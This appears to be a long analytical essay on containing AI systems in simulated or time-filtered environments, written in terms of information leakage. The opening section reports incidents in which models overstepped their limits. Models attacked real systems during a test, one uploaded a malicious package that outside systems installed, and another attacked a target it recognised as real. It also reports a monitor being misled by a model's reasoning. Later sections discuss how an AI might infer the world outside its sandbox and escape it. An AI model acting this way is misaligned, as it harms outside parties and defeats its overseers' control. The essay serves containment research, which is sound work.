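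The models were in a test, but some of the systems they reached were real. The relevant secret is therefore whether those systems were simulated. Anthropic at first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It added that it should not have relied only on what the models said to make strong claims about what they believed.

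In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the original model clearly judged 1% to be signs of a real system, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the remaining 27%.

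This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original didn't. We also can't convert the 79% into bits without knowing how often the copies would call simulated results real, since a guesser that always answered "real" would have scored 100%.

An internal research model is a closer comparison because it spent part of its run investigating whether the internet was real. It judged that 31% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, while a separate copy of the model put the figure at 66%. The model concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet, and did so again in 75% of replays. When researchers later asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly admitted bias every time.

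### Information available and information acted on

An AI's actions can carry much less information about the secret than its observations do, but never more, by the data-processing inequality. Anthropic tested this by replaying Mythos 5's run from just before it committed to uploading the package. In about 11% of replays without added evidence, the model wrote that its target might be real. This rose to 88% when Anthropic added evidence that the target was real. But the model went on to take actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence.

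The same conversion applies here, where the secret is whether the evidence was added. If the evidence is equally likely to be present or absent, a guess based on the model's written reasoning is right 88.5% of the time, which implies at least 0.49 bits of Shannon leakage and 0.82 bits of min-entropy leakage. The model's choice to act or not leaks about zero bits, so someone who measured only its actions could conclude that it had never received the evidence.

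The model did respond to more explicit information. When the output included an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, even though it was still available to the model.

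Mythos 5's internal activity may also have contained information that its writing left out. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's output described them as real. This is weak evidence, because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and attacked it anyway. When researchers questioned it at various points in the run, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real only reduced the share of replays in which it interacted with the target from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. Its behavior depended on whether it had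 authorization, which a measurement of leakage about whether the target was simulated or real would have missed.

Extra information can make a real observer less accurate, although it never does so for an ideal one. When Anthropic gave an automated monitor the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A low detection rate from one monitor or model is therefore weak evidence that an environment reveals little about whether it is real.

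*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, predicts that a sufficiently capable AI will recognize the real world with great confidence because it is much larger and more detailed than any simulation. The incidents show that a model can have strong evidence of being in the real world and still draw the wrong conclusion, or draw the right one and continue what it was doing anyway. They don't refute the prediction, which concerns systems far more capable than these models.

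In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, with 150 runs per model, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer Anthropic models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Such a test can't fully separate biased reasoning from good detection, because the model really is in a simulation.

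## Language models cut off from later history

Researchers have also tried to hide part of the world on a large scale by training language models only on text from before a given year. That text is each model's only source of information, and everything that happened later is the hidden outside. Later events are on record, so anyone can check how much information about them reached the model.

Researchers built these models for purposes other than testing containment. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth want to study how people in the past reasoned, without the hindsight of a modern model. Hindsight is also a problem for economists who test forecasting methods on past data, because a model that has read about a recession may seem to predict it. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe training only on text available by each date as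 a way to eliminate this leakage "by construction". In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) hope to learn how well language models handle things absent from their training data, and mention a proposal to test whether a model could rediscover general relativity.

| Model | Text ends in | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
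| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words |
| Wieszcz-XIX (Polish) | 1918 | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 (Classical Chinese) | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |

### How later text gets past a filter

Talkie's training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove later material, which judges each document by the short sequences of words in it. Some later text still got through. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division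 of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that these leaks can come from modern documents with the wrong date, or from old documents with a later introduction or footnotes.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and publishers' details from the training text for TypewriterLM. They later traced two leaked answers to their probable sources. One gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, a fact that appears in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. The other, from an earlier version of the model, described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The catalog may give only the first volume's year for a long-running series, so volumes from decades after the cutoff passed the filter. The researchers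 have not yet traced a third answer, which correctly gave 1919 as the founding year of the International Labour Organization.

Catalog dates were also unreliable for the Polish models. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions, and the date field had flagged none of them. Kocur also searched for words such as "hitler" and "gestapo", for copyright notices and for later years, but such searches produce many false alarms. Stalin was a surname in the press of 1914, a scanning error turned the year 1289 into 1989, and a loan made in 1908 ran until 1968. The checks, which also removed duplicates, cut 2.47% of the text.

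After training the models, Kocur found that some later text remained in the corpus. A library of literary works classified each book by the period of the original, so modern translations counted as old. They included 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Known later text makes up 0.04% of the corpus, or about 9 million bytes. If every doubtful work from this library is also later, the share is 0.38%.

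Many old Chinese books have no date in their files. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a first attempt that dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The corpus had little text from after 1644, yet it contained twentieth-century works. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, its most probable continuation was the start of the next reign name.

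For the second attempt, Liu used a modern language model to classify most of the books and deleted paragraphs containing certain later names and phrases. A search for the same names and phrases found almost nothing, but this confirmed only that the deletion rules had run. Searches for other terms found at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924.

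Later information can also enter while researchers process the text or train the model. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription systems sometimes insert modern facts when transcribing scans of old pages. They also used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold conversations. After this training, an earlier version spoke in lists. To limit modern influence, Luo and colleagues allowed TypewriterLM's example answers to contain only words from an old source passage and a short list of grammatical words. The questions still came from modern models or from a model trained on those models' questions.

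*TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) says that its model "cannot know" about the airplane. But Luo and colleagues report that a model from the same project still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

In the online discussion *History LLMs* (iamwil, 2025), Göttlich explains that the Ranke-4B team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when there are several candidates. During training, the team checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but none from after it. Neither Göttlich's comments nor the team's article includes a leakage rate.

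### Surprise in bits per byte

A language model can assign a probability to any text by predicting it piece by piece. The *surprise* of the text is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability. It is also the number of bits an ideal compression program would need to store the text if it used the model's predictions. Dividing by the length of the text gives the surprise in *bits per byte*:

surprise = −log₂ p(text) / length in bytes

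In English, one character usually takes up one byte. A figure per byte allows comparisons between models that divide text into different tokens.

Levine and colleagues calculated talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The average surprise rises after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated between 1700 and 2025. TypewriterLM's surprise averages 1.235 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones, compared with 1.138 and 1.605 for talkie. Surprise stays fairly flat throughout for Llama 3.1, a modern model.

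These averages suggest that the filters removed most of the later history, but rare leaks barely affect them. For example, talkie's curve rises after 1930 even though the model contains information about Roosevelt's laws and the United Nations.

To estimate how much a model has learned from leaked text, one can compare it with a model known to be clean. Suppose the clean model needs 96 bits to encode a 60-byte description of a later event, or 1.6 bits per byte, while the suspect model needs only 78 bits, or 1.3 per byte. The estimated leak is the difference, 18 bits:

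estimated leak = log₂( p_suspect(text) / p_clean(text) )

This is Clarkson and colleagues' belief-based measure, with the clean model's probability as the starting belief. The suspect model might also be better at predicting English in general, so a fairer estimate subtracts the difference between the two models on similar text about events before the cutoff.

Kocur made this kind of double comparison, but with modern models instead of a clean one. The test used 14 terms from the period and 14 from after 1918, each in a sentence in the period's style. The table gives the average surprise in bits per byte.

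| Model | Period terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX, 349 million parameters | 0.886 | 3.947 |
| Bielik (modern Polish model) | 1.390 | 1.263 |
| papuGaPT2 (modern Polish model) | 1.502 | 1.222 |

Wieszcz-XIX's loss was about 3.06 bits per byte higher on the later terms than on the period terms, while Bielik's was 0.13 lower. Wieszcz-XIX's loss was just as high on 14 other modern words, including those for radar, penicillin and helicopter. This suggests that the gap was not only due to Kocur having used some of the later terms to filter the training text.

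Kocur also gave Wieszcz-XIX unfinished sentences about later events, and it completed them with invented details. In its completions, the fall of the Berlin Wall was the collapse of a building in 1896 that killed a crown prince, and Poland joined the European Union in 1669. These results show that the model lacks a great deal of later history, but they can't measure how much leaked into it, because the modern models in the comparison were trained on text about the later events.

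Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained it on text from the web. On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its twin on core language and numeracy tasks, but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The researchers suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain the rest. Hidden information therefore accounts for only part of the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one.

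### A deliberate leak

Liu measured the effect of a known leak by training two small models. The first was trained on the corpus that was meant to end in 1840. The second was trained on the same corpus plus 34 million characters of later court records and books, an addition of 2.7%. Liu tested both on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, which neither model's training data included.

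For events up to the 1810s, the numbers of bits the two models needed differed by no more than about 2%. For events from the 1840s on, the model without the extra records needed 10% to 20% more. Liu also compared each model with a modern one, Qwen2.5. Relative to Qwen, the model without the records needed 1.33 times as many bits per character for events after 1840 as for events before 1820. For the model with the records, the figure was 1.16.

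The two models began to diverge in the 1820s, well before the intended cutoff. The court chronicles in the original corpus end in 1820 because officials did not finish the next reign's chronicles until 1856. This gap accidentally hid much of what happened in the last 20 years before the cutoff.

The method detected a leak of 2.7% but missed much smaller ones. None of Liu's tests of the final model revealed the later books and notes that the text searches had found. A rise in surprise after the cutoff doesn't prove that a model is free of leaks, because later events were still harder to predict, by a factor of 1.09, for an older model whose training text included the test history itself.

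### Asking about later events

Luo and colleagues also asked TypewriterLM, talkie and several other historical models directly about 1,744 events. Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. A modern model, Gemini, judged the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the additional information.

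The best version of TypewriterLM by the strict standard answered one of 1,168 questions about later events correctly (0.1%), or seven (0.6%) by the relaxed standard. These low rates are weak evidence that it hadn't read about later events, because it also answered only 6.2% of the questions about earlier events correctly by the strict standard and 20.3% by the relaxed one. It had read about many of those earlier events and still couldn't describe them, so it may also have read about later events that it failed to recall.

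Talkie's conversational version did better on events before its cutoff, answering 34.5% of questions correctly by the strict standard and 53.3% by the relaxed one. Of 1,025 questions about later events, it answered none correctly by the strict standard and about nine by the relaxed one. A test of about a thousand questions can therefore almost completely miss a leak that talkie's developers had already noticed.

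### Predicting an event without a leak

A model may assign a high probability to a later event because earlier evidence pointed to it. Astronomers had calculated the solar eclipse of May 1919 years in advance, so a model trained on text up to 1913 could give its date without any leak. The name of a major event can also be predictable because its words were already in ordinary use. For Wieszcz-XIX, the Polish phrase for "Second World War", whose words were all ordinary in 1900, had a surprisal of only 0.73 bits per byte, compared with 8.17 for NKWD, the abbreviation for the Soviet secret police.

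*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured how well language models can predict outcomes without a leak. The researchers gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. A model whose training text ended in 2011, and so couldn't have included the answers, had an AUROC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the formula from the previous section would give a min-entropy leakage of at least 0.14 bits for this score. The highest score for a model that couldn't have seen most of the answers was 0.64. When asked whether the US central bank had raised or lowered interest rates, a group of models with no leak reached 0.79, and the researchers don't know what regularity the models used.

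To show evidence of memory, a suspect model therefore has to do better than a clean model on the same questions, not just better than chance. Six of seven modern models did so on economic growth, which is evidence that they remember which years were strong. Small samples limit what such comparisons can establish. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared each model's performance on outcomes before and after its cutoff, the results were too uncertain to show whether the models remembered anything.

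The clean model also has to be equally good at predicting the kind of text in the test. Liu trained a third small model without books from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. It needed 17% more bits to predict text about events after 1840 than the model with the 1840 cutoff did, although neither was trained on the records of those years. The difference arose because the model with the 1840 cutoff was better at predicting the official prose of the Qing in general. It is about as large as the effect of the deliberate leak.

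Researchers can avoid the problem of prediction by looking directly for leaked documents. One method scores how well a model predicts a document's least likely words, since a model should do better on text it has seen. Arunkumar and colleagues found that these scores mainly reflect a document's era and type. Searching the training text was more reliable. In the searchable corpus of the model OLMo-2, the central bank's documents stopped in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Outsiders can search only what a developer publishes, and Willison observed in *Introducing talkie* that talkie's developers did not release its training text with the model.

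Whether prediction counts as leakage depends on what the builders want to know. By the chain rule, the Shannon leakage from the whole training text is the sum of what the old text reveals about later events and what the leaked text adds for someone who has read the old text. A comparison with a clean model estimates only the second part, which is the right figure for judging a filter. Builders who want to keep an AI ignorant of the outside need to count both parts, because an AI can use a correct inference just as well as a leaked fact.

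### An AI that looks for clues

An advantage of filtering by date is that people writing in 1900 didn't know what would happen in 1918, so they couldn't reveal it even by accident. Similarly, a virtual world sealed before a coin toss decides whether it will be a test can't reveal the result. If every document had the right date and nobody had altered it, the documents could contain only predictions about later events. The leaks came from documents that were misdated or later altered. The builders of a virtual world can't use a date to separate out safe material, because they already know most of what they want to hide.

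Even a perfectly dated collection depends on later history, because people later chose which texts to preserve and scan. Four fifths of the Polish text comes from a single library's collection. Twentieth-century editors added modern punctuation to all of Liu's Chinese texts. An observer might also notice far more copies of one minor author's work than of others', and guess that the author later became famous.

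Removing information can leave a noticeable gap. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes a scale of how much web pages reveal about events after a chosen date, from 0 for nothing relevant to 4 for the answer itself. A page can score as high as 3 for not mentioning an event, if it is a comprehensive source that readers would expect to mention it.

The tests of historical models reveal little about how well a capable AI could use such clues. They measure what fairly weak models predict, or how they answer questions about particular events. Nobody gave these models a reason to work out what was missing, or the means to search their training text for inconsistencies. TimeCapsule answered none of the 1,744 questions correctly by the strict standard, even those about events before its cutoff, so it is unlikely to learn much from the words "Digitized by Google".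 A more capable AI might try to work out what Google is and why its name appears in books from so many publishers.

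## How much can be inferred from a few bits

A more capable AI could learn more from the same clues than the historical models did, but people disagree about how much more. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used a short story and commentary to argue that a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount from very little data.

### The alien message

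In the story, stars visible from Earth begin to brighten or dim, one each second. After a month and a half, these changes amount to 4,194,304 bits. Scientists notice that the sequence roughly repeats every 32 bits and also every 16,384 bits, so they arrange it as a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. According to one of the two theories that remain after years of analysis, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. To avoid fitting theories to noise, the scientists show new students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

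A second grid arrives ten years later and shows the same objects after small movements. The third shows how the movements change, and physicists have to revise their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. People have now inferred the geometry of the senders' world from the first four million bits and much of its physics from about 21 million. They become reasonably certain that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. They eventually work out the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and take over.

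In the commentary, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It takes at least three frames to show acceleration, because two give only one speed.

### Short laws and halved possibilities

The argument relies on the laws of physics having short descriptions, and on each bit of observation being able to rule out a large share of the possibilities. Suppose the hypotheses that predict a 1 as the next bit have a total probability of q, and the rest predict a 0. The average share of probability that the observation eliminates is

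q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

This is at most one half, which it reaches when q is ½. Ten bits of this kind reduce 1,024 equally likely hypotheses to one, and 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, could identify any theory that can be described in a kilobyte. One of Yudkowsky's defenders guesses that general relativity can be described in less. The first grid contains over 500 kilobytes.

The halving is only an upper limit. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Reaching the limit would take Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable hypothesis, weights each by its simplicity, and updates by Bayes' rule. No computer can fully carry this out. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close.

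Hector Zenil's team at King's College London tested how well language models find patterns in sequences, compared with an ideal system that could predict everything that isn't random. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that some newer models did worse than older ones.

### What a falling apple shows

A computational physicist who writes as titotal objected in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), mainly because many simpler theories fit the same frames. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could accelerate downwards by nature. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.

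The universal distribution, which halves a theory's weight for each additional bit of description, shows how serious this objection is. After the frames, the odds of theory A against theory B are

2^(K(B) − K(A)) × p(frames | A) / p(frames | B)

where K is the length of a theory's description in bits. If general relativity takes 7,000 bits more than a rule that things accelerate downwards, it has to predict the frames 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ times better to draw level. Millions of bits of video could provide that much evidence, but only if the two theories predict different pixels. If they predict the same ones, the second factor is 1, and neither greater intelligence nor more frames will help general relativity catch up.

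The differences are far too small for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple about a billionth of a meter, or a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimeter. (titotal forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass, and so gives a distance over ten times smaller.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by only about one part in a billion.

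More frames soon stop helping, because the twenty-first mostly repeats what the first twenty showed. titotal concludes that intelligence can't replace experiments designed to isolate one variable. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, for example, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to consider a hypothesis. An ideal reasoner that weighs every computable theory is considering general relativity before it sees the first frame. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the theory would have a fairly high probability, and the objections are much stronger against that claim.

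### Richer images and longer descriptions

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that real images contain much more than a falling object. Shadows indicate a light source, colored fringes show that the lens bends different colors by different amounts, and the background may contain trees and sky. They argue that apples and grass are also evidence, since a world with only Newton's laws would have no chemistry to produce them. titotal answers that three color channels are far from a full spectrum, and that a simulated apple needs no chemistry.

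Another reply is that general relativity may not be much longer to state than Newton's theory for a mind that already knows the mathematics of curved space. A program that solves Einstein's equations is long, but the equations are short. This could greatly reduce the 7,000-bit handicap in the example. But it provides no evidence for relativity, and without observations of light or electromagnetism there is little reason to prefer curved space.

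The spaceship example also helps both sides. titotal uses it to show that the frames don't establish gravity. But Einstein reached general relativity partly by imagining a physicist in an accelerating elevator who can't tell acceleration from gravity. An AI that noticed the same ambiguity might think of the theory the same way, though the frames would give it no reason to believe the theory is true.

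A complete explanation of the frames also has to specify the observer's location. The laws of physics alone don't predict a picture of an apple, so the AI also has to specify a planet, apples, a camera, and the way the camera encodes light. These details probably take many more bits than the laws, so an ideal reasoner may prefer more complicated laws that lead to the picture more directly. One defender guesses that all the connecting details would fit in a megabyte, and that a gigabyte of video could provide enough evidence to justify them. Whether this works depends on how much of the video remains after compression, which nobody in the debate has calculated.

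In a virtual world, an explanation that includes the outside has to be longer still, because it must also cover the builders, their computer and their program. The AI may find it simpler to assume that nothing exists outside the virtual world. An outside world becomes the better explanation only if it accounts for enough details that would otherwise seem arbitrary, such as a 24-hour day.

A virtual world also differs from a webcam because its images need not reflect the physics of the outside world. Near the end of the article, titotal reveals that its apple and grass pictures were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. No reasoner could have found the real laws of gravity by studying how those programs moved objects. The senders in Yudkowsky's story, by contrast, transmitted pictures of their own world.

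### Long observation

Babcock and colleagues contrast Yudkowsky's view with that of Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, who argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. Babcock and colleagues doubt that human intuition is a good guide to what an AI could learn from a body of text, and say that existing theory can't answer the practical question.

Today's language models learn much as George describes. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens and could still describe only a minority of the events before its cutoff. But once a system has learned a lot, it can infer a great deal from a small clue. Someone who knows the history of computing can date a document to within a few decades from the word "Google" alone. So George could be right about how long it takes to build up knowledge, even if Yudkowsky is right about how little new information a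 knowledgeable mind needs.

### Prior knowledge and leaked bits

Greater intelligence can't exceed a correct limit on capacity, because the calculation already assumes a perfect reasoner. The cryptographer Skorski gives the example of a random 128-bit key. Receiving 10 bits of extra information raises the probability of guessing the key from 2⁻¹²⁸ to at most 2⁻¹¹⁸, however clever the guesser is.

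Yudkowsky's story doesn't violate any such limit. The counting bound allows 4,194,304 bits to distinguish 2^4,194,304 possible outsides. He compares people who are reassured that a limit exists to someone who puts on a flame-retardant suit after hearing that a supernova's power is bounded.

Leakage measures leave out what the AI already knows. Suppose a world has a min-capacity of 1 bit, and its builders think the AI considers 1,024 theories of the outside's physics equally likely. They expect its chance of naming the right theory to be at most 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. But if the AI already gives the right theory a probability of 25%, the same bit can raise its chance to 50%.

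The AI might also reach that 25% inside the virtual world just by thinking. Bayes' rule assumes an observer has already worked out every mathematical consequence of what it knows, but a real AI takes time to do this. Its confidence can therefore rise above where it was on arrival by more than the capacity allows. To get a limit that holds, the builders would have to start from the beliefs the AI would have once it had finished thinking, and they don't know what those are.

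A valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, but reasoning alone may not get an AI very far in physics. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that many mathematically consistent theories describe universes other than ours, so only observation can select the right one. A preference for simple theories narrows the choice, but the AI has no guarantee that the outside world is simple.

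### Observers with limited computing power

Capacity can also greatly overstate what a real AI will learn. An RSA public key, which people use to encrypt messages, contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who knows the primes can calculate the private key. The primes are easy to recover from a small product such as 3,233, which is 53 × 61, but if each prime has about 300 digits, no publicly known method can recover them in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

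Suppose the builders display such a public key in a virtual world. Only one pair of primes fits it, so the remaining entropy of the private key is zero. By the standard measures, the display has leaked the entire private key, about 2,000 bits, even though an AI could study the public key for years without being able to work out the private key.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the perfect reasoner with a chosen set V of prediction methods. These could be all neural networks of a certain size, or all programs that finish within a certain time. In the notation for a secret X and an observation Y,

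H_V(X | Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(x | y) for any method f in V

usable information = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

Here f(x | y) is the probability the method assigns to the true secret given the observation, and H_V(X) is the corresponding figure without the observation. Usable information equals Shannon leakage if V contains every possible method, but if V contains only fast methods, the public key provides almost no usable information about the private key.

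Suppose two lamps are both on or both off during a test, while exactly one is on in ordinary use, and all four combinations are equally likely. The lamps leak 1 bit about whether a test is running. But an observer that can only add up a separate score for each lamp gets no usable information, because each lamp is as likely to be on during a test as in ordinary use. If the builders add a third lamp that lights up when the first two match, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the Shannon leakage is still 1 bit.

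The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message gives a reader with limited computing power more usable information, even though it adds no Shannon information. Similarly, a filter between the outside and a virtual world can make a leak much easier to use, for example by translating a coded log into plain language.

Usable information is also easier to estimate from recorded runs. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, as long as the set of methods isn't too complex. The trained guessers described earlier effectively measure the information usable by guessers of their own kind. Usable information can be negative for an individual observation, which, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), means that the model would have predicted better without the input.

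### When a few bits unlock many

Cryptographers have several measures of entropy for observers with limited computing power. Roughly, a secret has *k* bits of *unpredictability entropy* if no circuit below a certain size can guess it with probability above 2^(−k). It has *k* bits of *HILL entropy* if no such circuit can distinguish it from a secret that really has *k* bits of min-entropy. Reyzin (2011), in *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography*, notes that these definitions can give different answers and that it is unclear which is right.

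For an ideal observer, *b* leaked bits reduce the min-entropy of a secret by at most *b* bits on average. This rule can fail for observers with limited computing power. Suppose a virtual world displays an encrypted file whose original contains a million random bits, and the key has 256 bits. An ideal observer can list the 2²⁵⁶ files it could be, so at most 256 bits of uncertainty remain. A limited observer learns practically nothing about the original. If someone then writes the key on a wall in that world, the ideal observer gains at most 256 bits, but the limited observer gains all million.

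Fuller and Reyzin (2012), in *Computational Entropy and Information Leakage*, prove a weaker rule for a related measure. If λ bits leak, the entropy falls by λ bits and the quality of the guarantee falls by a factor of 2^λ. For example, if an observer has at most a 2⁻⁶⁰ advantage in telling the secret from a truly random one, a leak of 20 bits raises this limit to 2⁻⁴⁰. A leak of 60 bits leaves no guarantee, and the 256-bit key is far longer than that.

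Such guarantees also depend on assumptions about what is hard to compute. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers must be slow, and a highly capable AI might find a faster method. An AI that remembers its observations can also decode them later, when it has more computing power, so usable information can increase even after the AI has stopped seeing anything new in the virtual world.

### Random-looking and learnable data

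Some data looks random to a limited observer, while other data contains patterns it can learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. They look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of some data within a time limit:

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(data))

The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can learn. The second term is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, the amount of information that still looks random to the observer.

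The argument from short laws has a gap, because a short description can be extremely hard to find. Even listing every 300-bit program would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Suppose a program generates a million bits of terrain from a random 256-bit seed. The Shannon entropy of the terrain is only 256 bits, but if the generator is cryptographically secure, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. An AI with limited computing power could study the terrain indefinitely without finding the short rule behind it.

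Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the state of cellular automata after 48 steps. These are simple simulations in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and that of its two neighbors. The models quickly mastered rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54. All three rules are equally short, so the length of a world's laws is a poor guide to what an AI can learn by watching it.

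The order of the information matters too. In another experiment, models learned from chess games that listed either the moves first or the final position first. Starting with the final position made the games harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from them if they had enough computing power.

Epiplexity doesn't measure leakage, because its definition doesn't mention a secret. A virtual world could teach an AI a complicated game without revealing anything about the outside. Epiplexity also depends on what the AI already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the structure left to learn from a simulator can collapse once the learner has its source code. Low epiplexity may therefore mean that the AI already knows the world's program.

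### The Einstein test

In an Einstein test, researchers give an AI only the knowledge that existed before a scientific breakthrough and see whether it can make the breakthrough itself. In one version, a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

In the Croatian news report *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, Berecki writes that projects such as Machina Mirabilis limited an AI to knowledge from the early twentieth century, and that it did not discover relativity or quantum physics on its own. Berecki adds that AI can produce many hypotheses and design excellent experiments, but people still have to recognize which ideas make sense.

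These failures are weak evidence about how much information the old texts contain. Models trained only on historical text are small, and they often can't reproduce facts from their training text. A far more capable model might succeed with the same text, but nobody can easily build one, because the strongest models are trained on modern text that explains relativity.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models find patterns well and are getting better at formal proof, but lack a way to invent new kinds of explanation. This is a reason to expect even stronger models to fail. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes the argument in detail. Newton's theory fitted almost all the data of Einstein's time, apart from a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century,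 which astronomers had explained by an unseen planet, Vulcan. An AI that learns by correcting its errors would probably have added the planet too.

This history partly supports Yudkowsky, since Einstein needed very little new data. But he also knew centuries of physics and astronomy, including the laws of electromagnetism, none of which appears in three frames of an apple. Confirming the theory still required later observations, such as those of starlight bending during the 1919 eclipse.

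A success would also need careful checking, because the model might have read about relativity in a misdated document, or researchers who know the answer might have steered it with their questions. According to The Decoder, Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. If a researcher chose those assumptions from 1,024 equally plausible sets, the hint would contain only 10 bits.

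## Whether a count of bits measures strategic significance

A ten-bit hint might help an AI derive general relativity, while ten bits of the serial number of a lamp in the builders' office would probably be useless to it. Leakage measures that depend only on probabilities count these leaks as equal, but builders care about harm, which can differ greatly between leaks with the same number of bits.

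Shannon leakage measures the value of information to one kind of observer. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news to someone facing a particular decision. In their 2014 paper on additive leakage, Alvim and colleagues show that Shannon leakage is this value for an observer who announces a probability for each possible secret and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. An AI that wants to escape or win somebody's trust has a different goal, so the same number of bits may be worth much more or much less to it.

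### Assigning worth to facts

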